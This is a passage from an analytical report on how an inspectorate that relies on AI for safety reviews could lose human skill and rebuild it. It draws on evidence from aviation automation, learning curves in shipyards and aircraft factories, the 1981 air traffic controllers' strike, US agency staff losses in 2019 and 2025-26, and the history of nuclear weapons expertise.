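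Supervising the automation might preserve these skills if pilots followed its work closely. Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in performance. This is only a correlation among 16 people, and the pilots who daydreamed more may already have been worse navigators.

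Casner and colleagues recommend either more frequent practice or more active monitoring, but they doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails. For an inspectorate, regular manual reviews therefore seem safer than telling reviewers to watch the AI system more carefully. Aviation already limits how long pilots may go without practice. Casner and colleagues report that US pilots may go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments. An inspectorate could set a similar limit for manual reviews, though it would have to test its reviewers to find out how many months to allow.

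## Production records and the rate at which organisations forget

An inspectorate could get worse at reviews even if annual tests showed that none of its reviewers had lost any skill. Its most experienced people may have retired, or a reorganisation may have moved reviewers to types of plant they do not know. Economists estimate this kind of organisational forgetting from production records, mainly those of shipyards and aircraft factories.

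### The learning curve with forgetting

Factories usually need less labour per unit as they build more of the same thing. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% with every doubling of the number already built. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, gives the standard formula for this learning curve, which amounts to

L = A · E^(−b)

where L is the labour needed for the next unit, A is the labour needed for the first, E is experience and b sets the speed of learning. Wright's curve has b = 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. In the traditional version, E is simply the number of units built so far, so an aircraft finished 20 years ago counts for as much as one finished last month.

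In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple let experience wear away instead:

E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here q(t−1) is last month's output and δ is the share of experience that the organisation retains from one month to the next. If δ is 1, nothing is lost and the model reduces to the traditional curve. If δ is 0.96 and the factory builds two aircraft a month, experience grows until it reaches 50 aircraft, where the monthly loss of 4% equals the two aircraft added. At a constant monthly output q, experience levels off at q/(1−δ), and labour per unit then stops falling however long production continues.

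An organisation can therefore forget while it is still working. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* makes this point and also describes the more familiar case, in which a factory is less productive after a stoppage than before it. Forgetting is much harder to detect when output is steady, because it only makes learning look slower. Benkard notes that a record of steady output might fit a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting just as well as a learning rate of 25% with 5% forgetting. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need records in which output rises and falls a lot.

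### The Liberty ships

The best-known dispute about how fast organisations forget concerns the Liberty ships, standard cargo ships that the United States built during the Second World War. Thompson (1999) reports in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* that 16 shipyards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, by far the largest production run of any class of ship.

Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded that the shipyards forgot quickly. The essayist kingcnut puts their estimate at 15% to 25% a month in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, which retells a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo. Benkard gives the same range for the two earlier studies of forgetting taken together, one on the ships and one on service franchises.

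Peter Thompson, an economist, then went back to the original records in the US National Archives. In the published version of the 1999 paper, Thompson (2001) showed that including the yards' investment in equipment changed the estimates of how much they had learned. Part of the rise in productivity had also come from building lower-quality ships. In these records, a yard that cuts corners looks as though it is learning, and could look as though it is forgetting when it restores quality. An inspectorate that tracked only the hours spent on each review would have the same problem.

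Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used new archival data to estimate the rate of forgetting. The rates he found were much lower than the earlier estimates and "may well be zero". The data allowed him to control for changes in the mix of ships each yard was building, which matters because a yard that switches to an unfamiliar design needs more labour for a while even if it has forgotten nothing.

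According to kingcnut, Thompson's rate was 3% to 6% a month, which would mean a yard lost half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for 6%, but at 3% the yard would lose less than a third in that time. kingcnut also leaves out the possibility that the rate was zero.

The table applies these rates to an imaginary yard that follows Wright's 20% curve and whose experience has levelled off. The yard stops for a year, then restarts with a workforce of the same size.

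| Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year's stop | Output on restarting, compared with before | Output a year after restarting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3% | 33% | 95% |
| 15% | 14% | 54% | 90% |
| 6% | 48% | 79% | 88% |
| 3% | 69% | 89% | 92% |

The disputed rates imply very different results for the first month after production resumes, but similar results after a year. A high rate of forgetting does not imply a long rebuild time, because a yard that loses 25% of its experience a month never has more than about four months' worth of output in its stock, and can replace most of that quickly. A yard that loses 3% a month has built up nearly three years' worth, and replacing even a third of it takes a long time.

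The table is probably too optimistic for an inspectorate, though. The model assumes that an organisation relearns simply by producing, so the yard can put its whole workforce back to work at once. But an inspectorate can take on only as many recruits as its qualified reviewers can teach.

### Lockheed's airliner

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, in a volatile market and in close competition with the very similar McDonnell Douglas DC-10. Its output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft a year, which makes the L-1011 a much better test of forgetting than a military contract with steady output. Benkard obtained Lockheed's record of the labour used to build each aircraft.

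At first the record looked like an ordinary learning curve. By the 112th aircraft, in the fifth year, labour had fallen to about 226,000 hours, roughly a sixth of what the first had needed. It then rose to a second peak at the 181st aircraft, finished in March 1980.

Benkard tested several explanations for the rise. The machinists' union was on strike for the last three months of 1977, but output was already very low by then, so the strike had little effect on the production schedule. Labour per aircraft also peaked more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on through the slump, labour per aircraft should have peaked when output was lowest, but it peaked when output had recovered. A new model introduced in 1978 explained part of the rise, but not its timing.

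Allowing for forgetting, by adding δ to the traditional formula, removed about four-fifths of the variation that the formula had left unexplained. In Benkard's preferred estimate, Lockheed retained 96% of its experience from month to month, or 61% over a year. It also learned faster than Wright's curve predicts, with labour falling by about 36% for each doubling of retained experience. On these figures, stopping production for a year would raise the labour needed for the next aircraft by about 36%.

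This could happen without any worker forgetting anything, because Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not get the same people back when orders recovered. Its union contract made the disruption worse by giving senior workers the right to move into better jobs as these opened and to displace junior colleagues during layoffs. A single opening could therefore move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. Workers may also have forgotten some of what they knew, because one assembly job could take four weeks and they did not repeat it often. Benkard's data can't separate these causes.

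Experience also carried over only partly between similar products. Lockheed built the new model in the same plants as the older ones, with a shorter fuselage and fewer doors, but only about 70% of the experience from the older models carried over. The first aircraft of the new model needed about 25% more labour than an older model would have. If this holds for safety reviews, an inspectorate whose staff last reviewed an older reactor design has less relevant experience than you would expect from its files, even if no one has left.

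### How much of the loss comes from turnover

Researchers need data on individual workers to separate the causes of organisational forgetting. David and Brachet (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of ambulance companies and their staff. They found that staff turnover and individual skill decay both caused sizable losses, but the effect of turnover was twice as large.

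For a similar organisation, keeping staff would therefore prevent more of the loss than refresher training would. The ratio probably won't carry over to an inspectorate that has come to depend on AI. Ambulance crews who stay keep treating patients, whereas reviewers who stay to supervise an AI system may not do a full review for years. Skill decay could cause most of the loss in the early years of dependence, and turnover could become the main cause as the practised reviewers retire.

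The split also affects how the inspectorate should recover. Lapsed reviewers retrain faster than recruits, so an inspectorate that acts while it still employs them is in a much better position than its output figures alone would suggest.

### Whether forgetting is really something else

All these estimates are indirect. Economists observe that a factory needed more labour than the learning curve predicts and attribute the difference to forgetting, so any other cause of extra labour that is missing from the data can inflate the estimate. Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, studied forgetting in a laboratory partly because field data are "easily confounded by extraneous variables".

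Benkard estimated that 61% of experience was retained over a year, but without accounting for the new model being partly unfamiliar, the estimate was about 55%.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and individual learning and forgetting*, argue that the bias can be much larger. Two of them had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner as economists at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, and they knew what had disrupted the production line. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes how they added strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance to the model. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may demand spare parts, which the factory must take from unfinished aircraft. With these factors included, the model tracked the MD-80's costs closely, and forgetting was not needed to explain why they rose as output increased.

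They then applied the same approach to the L-1011, and forgetting again became less important. This result is weaker because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Still, it points to a gap in Benkard's analysis, which tested the strike's effect directly but had no direct measure of parts shortages.

Kleiner and colleagues also looked at costs around strikes at both companies. During a strike, workers stop practising, but managers replace them on the line and so keep up their knowledge. Clement reports that costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes and soon returned to normal. The three economists attribute this to individual workers getting out of practice.

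The small increase is not strong evidence against Benkard. If a firm loses 4% of its experience a month, a complete three-month stop would erase about 12% of it and raise labour per aircraft by only about 8%. The quick return to normal is harder to reconcile with the model, in which a firm producing at a steady rate would need about 17 months to regain half of the lost experience. But strikers generally return to their old jobs, while many laid-off workers never do. The strikes are good evidence that a short pause does little harm if the staff stay, but little evidence about what happens when they leave.

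A loss of 15% to 25% a month now looks far too high for the Liberty ships, since Thompson had better data on the same yards. For the L-1011, 4% a month is better treated as a high estimate than a settled one. Kleiner and colleagues claim that earlier work exaggerated forgetting, not that it is absent. There is also no particular reason to expect an inspectorate to forget at the same rate as an aircraft factory. Benkard points out that the three industries in which researchers had found forgetting when he wrote (aircraft, ships and service franchises) were all labour-intensive, with relatively high turnover and a lot of learning by individual workers. Safety reviews done by people are also labour-intensive, but an inspectorate with low turnover might forget more slowly.

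### Why these rates don't extend to long gaps

The shipyards and aircraft factories in these studies kept producing, apart from short disruptions. Extending their monthly rates of forgetting over decades gives absurd results. With Benkard's figures, an L-1011 line closed for 20 years would need nearly 480 times as much labour per aircraft as before it closed. The first L-1011 needed only about six times as much labour as the one that took the least, and a firm starting again should not do much worse than a firm starting from nothing.

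The formula is inaccurate partly because it assumes that all experience is lost at the same rate. Lockheed's drawings and tools did not lose 4% of their value every month, and the workers who remained could teach the newcomers. When a production line has been closed for 20 years, the drawings may survive, but suppliers may have stopped making the parts, and few former workers will be available to explain what the drawings leave out. A constant monthly percentage also can't represent sudden losses, such as when the last person who knows a process retires.

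Working relations also suffer when projects are far apart in time. *Do Projects Learn Across Space and Time?* (2026) uses evidence from the Olympics to argue that widely spaced projects are at a disadvantage compared with more regular ones. Organisational memory erodes during the gaps, and organisations reassign people, so each new team has less experience of working together.

The production records are therefore most useful to an inspectorate in the first year or two after its reviewers stop doing the work themselves. Estimates for a 20-year gap have to come from organisations that have restarted after one, such as the nuclear weapons laboratories.

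## What happened when agencies lost many experts at once

Several US government agencies have lost most of their experts within days or months because of a strike, a relocation or a political decision to shrink the civil service. Government auditors tracked what followed. The agencies had to keep working while they rebuilt, as an inspectorate would if it had to withdraw its AI system. In the two cases old enough to judge, output and headcount recovered well before experience did.

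### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

In August 1981 more than 11,000 air traffic controllers went on strike. The US government fired them and barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from rehiring them. *FAA Staffing* (1991) is one of a long series of reports on the aftermath by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Before the strike, the FAA had about 16,200 controllers. About 13,200 were fully qualified, meaning they could work every position in their area, and the rest were trainees. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) reports that about 6,700 controllers remained afterwards, of whom 5,000 were fully qualified. *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities* (McLure, 1986), testimony by a GAO official, gives a lower figure of 3,400 fully qualified controllers. The FAA therefore lost between 62%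 and 74% of its fully qualified controllers.

The FAA coped at first by reducing the work. Restrictions cut air traffic by about 20%, and the agency did not lift the last of them until December 1983. It also created the job of air traffic assistant to take over clerical tasks. Controllers worked a lot of overtime. At the New York Center, which handles aircraft flying between airports, they worked more than 54,000 overtime hours in fiscal 1985, or roughly 200 hours each. Supervisors at the busy facilities serving northern New Jersey spent almost 40% of their time controlling traffic themselves.

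GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1989) gives the staffing and traffic figures in the table. The last column is the traffic divided by the number of fully qualified controllers. A flight can count more than once because several facilities may handle it.

| | All controllers | Fully qualified | Flight operations in the fiscal year | Operations per fully qualified controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
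| July 1981 | 16,244 | 13,205 | 66.7 million | 5,100 |
| Fiscal 1985 | 12,532 | 8,315 | 71.4 million | 8,600 |
| Fiscal 1986 | 13,289 | 9,528 | 74.7 million | 7,800 |
| Fiscal 1987 | 13,984 | 9,798 | 79.1 million | 8,100 |
| Fiscal 1988 | 14,437 | 9,858 | 80.4 million | 8,200 |

The FAA restored its output before it rebuilt its expertise. By fiscal 1984 it was handling more traffic than in fiscal 1981, but a year later it still had 37% fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike.

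The date headcount recovered depends on which target is used. The FAA believed it had employed too many controllers before the strike, so it aimed for about 12,500 and reached that number in September 1985. GAO's *FAA's Air Traffic Controller Staffing Standards* (1987) criticised this kind of planning because the FAA had switched from staffing for peak hours to providing only minimum levels, and so had underestimated its needs.

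Measured against the size of the workforce before the strike, recovery took about nine years. The FAA had 17,200 controllers in September 1990, but that count included about 2,200 supervisors, whom it had not counted in 1981. Without them the total was about 15,000. The 1981 count probably included students at the FAA's academy, whom the 1990 count left out, so the real shortfall was smaller than the difference between the two totals.

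Experience took longest to rebuild. In 1990 the FAA had 10,800 fully qualified controllers, 18% fewer than the 13,200 it had before the strike, and was adding about 500 a year. At that rate it would have needed until 1995 to make up the difference. Rebuilding therefore took three years measured by traffic, four by the FAA's own staffing goal, about nine by headcount and perhaps 14 by experience.

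A shortage of teachers can't fully explain the 14 years. In the mentoring model, growth speeds up as each group of trainees qualifies and starts to teach. But the number of fully qualified controllers grew by at least 3,300 in the first four years and by only 2,500 in the next five. GAO (1987) reported that trainee numbers fluctuated with budget concerns and attrition. It also found that some facilities lacked qualified instructors even with extra overtime, so a shortage of teachers still limited training in some places. An agency with steadier funding and a higher target could probably have rebuilt faster.

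The FAA did shorten the training. Before the strike, controllers needed four to five years to qualify, partly because of rules on the minimum time in each pay grade. The government waived those rules, and the average time to qualify fell by about half. But only 58% of the recruits the FAA hired after the strike passed the academy course, and others dropped out at the facilities where they went next.

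New York's approach control facility, which handles aircraft near the airports, lost 105 of its 124 fully qualified controllers and had replaced 68 of them after four years. The New York Center lost a smaller share, 243 of 344, but had replaced only 57. McLure reports managers' estimates that 17% of academy graduates failed or withdrew at approach control, compared with 59% at the Center. Given the academy's pass rate, about 48 of every 100 recruits would qualify at approach control and 24 at the Center. Both figures are well below the 70% completion rate in the inspectorate's worked example. If reviewing proved as hard to learn as controlling traffic, rebuilding would take much longer than in the example.

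### Headcount and competence

By July 1987 the FAA had met Congress's target of 15,000 controllers. Its total for that fiscal year was 15,433, including 1,449 air traffic assistants, who had no training in controlling traffic. Fewer than 9,800 were fully qualified controllers. A year earlier, in *FAA's Air Traffic Controller Work Force* (1986), GAO had objected to a similar goal because it included people who did not control traffic, and had told the FAA to measure progress by the number of fully qualified controllers.

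Even that number may overstate the recovery if the new controllers weren't as good as the old ones. In a 1988 GAO survey of staff at the 84 largest facilities, most fully qualified controllers thought trainees were getting less than adequate training in using backup systems, handling emergencies, controlling traffic in bad weather and managing holding patterns. Trainees may rarely get to practise much of this during a shortened course. Airline pilots had similar trouble with instrument failures, which they seldom met on ordinary flights.

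Managers disagreed, and only 2% of them rated the training for bad weather as less than adequate. Controllers who had worked through the strike may have judged the newcomers harshly, and managers had an interest in approving of their own training, so we can't tell from the survey how competent the trainees were. GAO wrote that no realistic quantitative assessment of safety was possible.

The independent Flight Safety Foundation, which had also studied the system in 1981, reviewed the survey results for GAO. It concluded that the system in 1985 was not unsafe but provided less safety than before the strike, and that the safety margin was essentially unchanged in 1988. This review is the closest thing to an outside check on quality, though it relied heavily on the staff's opinions.

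Staffing also varied between facilities far more than national totals showed. In January 1991, 94% of controllers at Baltimore's approach control were fully qualified, compared with 49% at Chicago's. In 1989 the FAA began offering up to 20% extra pay at nine facilities that had trouble attracting experienced staff. More than a year later, 45% of the people added at those facilities were new hires, and only two of the approach control facilities had gained experienced controllers, with a combined gain of 17. Of 14 experienced controllers who transferred to New York's approach control, eight came from the towers at Kennedy and LaGuardia, which were not in the scheme. Extra pay at selected facilities can move scarce experts to where an agency most needs them, but it does little to reduce the overall shortage.

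The FAA's aviation safety inspectors, who check that airlines comply with safety rules, do work much closer to the inspectorate's. The FAA expanded their number from 1,500 in 1983 to 2,577 in September 1990, though there had been no mass dismissal of inspectors. Training did not keep up. Inspectors in six of the FAA's nine regions described their training in new aircraft technologies as "little" or "none". The academy was short of instructors, partly because experienced inspectors earned more in the field than they would have teaching. The FAA raised the instructors' pay grades in early 1990, but a senior official still expected the training problems to last until 1994 or 1995. An inspectorate would be wise to decide what it will pay its instructors before it recruits anyone.

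### The agriculture agencies' move to Kansas City

In October 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved most posts at its Economic Research Service and its research-funding agency, the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, from Washington to Kansas City. About 75% of the affected employees left rather than move, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020).

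GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) followed the two agencies for the next two years. The Economic Research Service produced fewer key reports, and the institute took longer to process grants. The Rural Blog's *Moving USDA research units from D.C. to K.C. made them less productive* (2023), citing the same investigation, reports that the research service published fewer than half as many journal articles as before. GAO found that both agencies had largely recovered in size and productivity by the end of September 2021.

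Most of their employees were new by then, and had less experience at the agencies than the people they replaced. In May 2022 the Agriculture Secretary, Tom Vilsack, told a Senate hearing that the two agencies had 650 workers and had hired about 450 since the move, Federal News Network reported. If all the new hires were still there, they made up about 69% of the staff.

The agriculture agencies lost at least as large a share of the affected staff as the FAA did, yet recovered their numbers in two years instead of nine. The most likely reason is that universities and other employers train economists and grant managers, whereas the FAA had to train most of its controllers itself. Inexperience is also less dangerous in research, since an economist who takes an extra six months to learn the data delays a report, while a half-trained controller could cause a collision. Report counts and grant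 times are poor measures of quality, so the agencies' output may have recovered less fully than those figures suggest.

An inspectorate would probably fall between the two. It could hire trained structural engineers, but it would still have to teach them to find faults in somebody else's safety case. It should also include the lost work in any decision to cut staff. GAO found in 2022 that when the Department of Agriculture analysed where to move its agencies, it left out the potential costs of losing staff and disrupting their work.

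### The federal cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's cuts to the civil service are too recent to show how long rebuilding takes, but they show how much expertise some oversight offices have to replace. Many employees left through the Deferred Resignation Program, which offered months of paid leave to people who agreed to resign.

The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management oversees the cleanup of sites that made nuclear weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the office's staff fell from 1,272 in fiscal 2023 to 856 at the end of fiscal 2025. Of the 409 people who left in fiscal 2025, 312 took deferred resignation, and 180 held posts the office considered critical to its mission. Fourteen nuclear engineers left and 19 remained, eight of whom will be eligible to retire by 2030.

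The office planned to hire about 174 people in fiscal 2026. Some may come from other parts of the department, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026), so part of the hiring could move the shortage there. The office could also make its shortage look smaller by lowering its staffing target. Its 856 people are 57% of the 1,515 it estimated in 2023 that it needed, but 90% of the 950 it now proposes. In March 2026, officials said they did not plan to change the scope of the work to match any change in staff numbers.

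New employees will also take a long time to become useful. Officials at the Hanford site in Washington state say that someone who has worked there for two to five years can still count as a "new hire" (Barber 2026, *Environmental Management brain drain grew worse in 2025, GAO finds*). The table compares official qualification times at Hanford with those for controllers.

| Job | Time to qualify |
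| --- | --- |
| Facility representative, nuclear clean-up | A year or more |
| Air traffic controller with earlier experience, 1997 | 1 to 2 years |
| New air traffic controller, 1997 | 2 to 4 years |
| New air traffic controller, before the 1981 strike | 4 to 5 years |
| Federal project director for certain large projects at Hanford | Up to 10 years |

These figures measure the time needed to gain an official qualification, and the waiver after the strike shows that rules can account for much of that time. The ten years at Hanford may also include waiting for a suitable project. But a safety reviewer's job is more like the project director's than the controller's, since both involve large, complicated projects that last for years, and a recruit can see only a few of them during training. Four years may therefore be too short a training period for the inspectorate.

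Hiring gains can also disappear quickly. The National Nuclear Security Administration, responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile, had about 1,800 federal staff in 2024, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024). Its planned staffing was then about 200 posts below the need identified in one of its own studies. It began to recruit and reached 1,991 staff early in fiscal 2025. By the second quarter of fiscal 2026 it had lost 236 people, or 11.9%, and had fewer staff than before the recruitment drive. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, attributes the fall to very limited hiring and to employees choosing to retire or resign. The agency has also cut back its oversight of nuclear material security, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026).

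Agencies across the government soon began refilling jobs that people had just left. Partnership for Public Service's *The replacement gap* (2026) matched 20,557 deferred resignations to new hires made by June 2026 in the same occupation and the same part of an agency. On average, the new employees started 1.4 pay grades lower than the people who resigned. The Partnership, a non-profit that promotes effective government, treats this gap as a loss of expertise. That is partly right, but newcomers usually start below the people they replace, and the analysis doesn't give the gap in an ordinary year for comparison.

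There is more direct evidence of harm at the tax agency, which lost 4,566 customer service representatives to deferred resignation. It fell short of its hiring goals and could not fully train all the replacements before the 2026 filing season. On its most popular telephone line, the average wait rose from 26 minutes to 45, and representatives answered 31% of calls, down from 46%. A government shutdown and new vetting rules had also slowed hiring, so the resignations were not the only cause.

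### Rehiring former staff

An agency can often recover faster by rehiring former employees than by training new ones, if it asks them before they find other work or lose their skills. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research and statistics arm of the US Department of Education, has tried this on a small scale. In March 2025 the department decided that the institute needed only 20 of its 192 staff. By January 2026, 170 had left.

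The institute started to rebuild in September 2025, six months after the decision, when it realised it lacked certain skills. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, published in December 2026, counted at least nine hires, at least seven of them people the department had laid off. They had been away for at most about 18 months and already knew the institute's surveys and contractors. But seven people are a very small part of 170. The department had also terminated 108 of the institute's contracts and then needed to reinstate, renegotiate or replace some of them.

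GAO concluded that the department had not understood what staff the institute needed when it made the cuts. An inspectorate whose AI system does most of the reviewing could easily make the same mistake, because nobody would notice a missing skill until a case required it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects a big increase in applications for advanced reactors, and GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, recommends that it improve its assessment of the workforce it needs.

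The Education Department's civil rights office could recall people even more easily, because they were still on the payroll. In March 2025 it gave layoff notices to 299 of its 575 staff and put them on paid leave. Courts blocked the dismissals, GAO reports, and the department withdrew the notices in January 2026. According to the Council for Exceptional Children, pay and benefits for these staff cost between $28.5 million and $38 million over about nine months, or roughly $95,000 to $127,000 per person. That is expensive for people who weren't working, but an agency that deliberately kept a much smaller reserve could have its members practise their skills while they were being paid.

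In 1981, a government ban kept the FAA from rehiring the more than 11,000 trained controllers who had gone on strike. In a 1986 survey, GAO found that over 60% of the workforce opposed rehiring any of the strikers, as did 85% of managers at the largest facilities. If the government had lifted the ban then, the returning controllers would have had to work closely with people who resented them, and building trust might have taken longer than refreshing their skills.

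The government lifted the ban on rehiring fired controllers in August 1993, and the FAA began taking them back two years later. By 2002 it had rehired 733, less than 7% of those it had fired. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997) says people who had worked as controllers before normally needed one to two years to qualify fully, about half as long as new recruits. This group also included former military controllers, so the figure does not isolate the effect of a 14-year absence.

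Controllers also spend some of that time learning the local airspace. In 1990, 761 FAA controllers who had been fully qualified at one facility had moved to another and not yet qualified there, even though they had not stopped working. A year of refresher training therefore looks reasonable for the inspectorate's lapsed reviewers, but only if they return to the kind of plant they used to review.

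### Replacements who retire together

The FAA's hiring in the 1980s created another shortage about 20 years later. Because it had recruited thousands of replacements within three or four years, many became eligible to retire at about the same time. GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2002) reports that the FAA expected nearly half of its roughly 15,000 controllers to leave by 2010. Training a replacement could take up to five years, yet the FAA generally hired one only after a controller had left. Rehiring the strikers gave little long-term relief, because officials thought many could retire at the same time as the existing staff.

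An inspectorate could avoid this by recruiting a group of reviewers every year or two over a decade and mixing ages within each group. This would also make it easier for a few experts to teach them. The inspectorate would take longer to reach full strength, so it would probably have to accept fewer cases in the meantime, as the FAA did in 1981.

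## How nuclear weapons expertise was lost and recovered

The FAA and the agriculture agencies kept working while they replaced their experts, but parts of the American nuclear weapons programme stopped. When the Cold War ended, the United States stopped designing, testing and producing new nuclear weapons and focused on maintaining the ones it had. Designers lost the work that had trained them, and a plant that made Fogbank, a classified material, closed. By 2000 the government needed Fogbank again, but almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left.

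### Whether nuclear weapons can be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, because some of the knowledge needed to make them can be lost. The published physics would survive a long period of disarmament, but if designers retired without training successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost. A country that wanted the weapons back would then have to reinvent much of what it had once known, because the old drawings would not be enough to make a copy.

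They suggest that a gap of two generations would be long enough for the expertise to be lost. The figure is only an illustration, since no country has stopped nuclear weapons work for that long and started again. The expertise could also be reinvented, though slowly. Modern archaeologists have taught themselves to make stone tools, a skill long extinct in industrial societies, although it is hard to know whether they use the same methods as their ancestors.

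The paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By early 1943 the physicists there already had the basic idea of an atomic bomb, and some expected the rest to be easy. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that the only difficulty would be producing the nuclear material. The first plan provided for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but the physicists had also badly underestimated the engineering.

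This history is evidence of how badly experts can estimate a job when they know only the theory. An inspectorate could make the same mistake if the people planning its recovery knew the safety standards but had never done a review. The history can't show that the missing knowledge was tacit, because MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the physicists may just have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering.

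MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. By then, designers used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, on some of the fastest machines in the world. They said that even the best programs only approximated reality, and that test results almost never matched their predictions exactly. Designers needed judgement to know which parts of a program to trust. One tried to capture this judgement in a classified textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic".

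A new designer with a suitable background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Interviewees put the number of good designers at 50 to 70 in the late 1980s, down from about 80 in 1976. These are estimates from memory, but they are close to the figures Dennis gives.

Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing that threatened their work, so they had a motive to stress their own judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most reason to defend the programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge. This makes the testimony more believable. However, most interviewees had worked only on sophisticated modern weapons with little margin for error, so simpler designs may have needed less judgement.

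### What later weapons programmes could copy

The countries that built the bomb later provide the best test of the argument, because some had good documents but few experienced people. The table is based on MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, some of which are approximate.

| Country | Start of programme to first atomic test | Had people from an earlier programme | Tried to copy an earlier design | First atomic test to first hydrogen test |
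| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 3 years (1942–45) | No | No | 7 years |
| Soviet Union | 4 years (1945–49) | No | Yes | 4 years |
| United Kingdom | 5 years (1947–52) | Yes | Yes | 5 years |
| France | 5 years (1955–60) | No | No | 8 years |
| China | 9 years (1955–64) | No | No | 3 years |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the first American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union. Even so, according to Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, the team had to repeat all the Americans' calculations and experiments. When Khariton asked for 70 people, someone asked why he needed so many, but he turned out to need many times that number.

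Britain had experienced people as well as documents to draw on. More than 20 members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some helped write a manual from memory. In 1944 British planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 staff to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British had also changed the bomb's design so much that it was no longer a copy of the American one.

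Documents and experienced colleagues therefore saved less work than either country had hoped. The time they saved is harder to estimate because every country in the table had to produce nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi could not separate the time spent on each.

The table also suggests that experienced teachers are not always the most important factor. Britain had the most help from such people but still took longer than the Soviet Union. MacKenzie and Spinardi explain that Britain had fewer resources and that other government organisations were reluctant to release skilled staff, whereas Stalin gave his programme enormous priority. An inspectorate with a few excellent teachers could be delayed in the same way if other departments would not lend it engineers.

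The results of first tests also fit poorly with a strong version of the argument. The later countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, whereas Livermore, which had chosen untried designs, did not have a successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

Three of the four later countries also moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge may matter less for this second step. The later countries knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, whereas doubts that it would work had delayed the Americans. Another likely reason is that each country already had a practised team. If so, an inspectorate whose engineers still did one kind of review by hand could probably relearn a related kind faster than one whose engineers did no reviews by hand.

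Buying equipment did not remove the need for skill. Iraq's programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money. Its staff searched the published literature successfully and bought much of the machinery they wanted from Western companies. The programme had still not produced a weapon by 1991, and MacKenzie and Spinardi cite an assessment that a lack of skilled people was its main weakness. This case does not isolate the effect of skill either, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed Iraq's intended source of plutonium.

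Mackenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that anyone reviving a weapons programme would know the task was possible and could recruit people with related skills from the civil nuclear industry. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the institutions and supplies of material that support a weapons programme.

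An inspectorate would have similar advantages, unless the engineering firms and foreign regulators it hoped to recruit from had also come to depend on AI.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore assigned David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. The laboratory wanted to know whether a country with limited resources could do the same, and the project became known as the Nth Country Experiment. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025), which collects declassified documents, has published the publicly available material on the project.

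The laboratory isolated the physicists from its own designers. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give away an answer. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but the physicists finished their final draft in December 1966, after more than two and a half years. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, later told them that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

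This is strong evidence against the idea that design knowledge exists only in experienced people. Three beginners produced a credible design in less time than Livermore's own recruits needed to become useful, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees. The comparison is a little unfair to the recruits, who had to learn to make much more advanced weapons.

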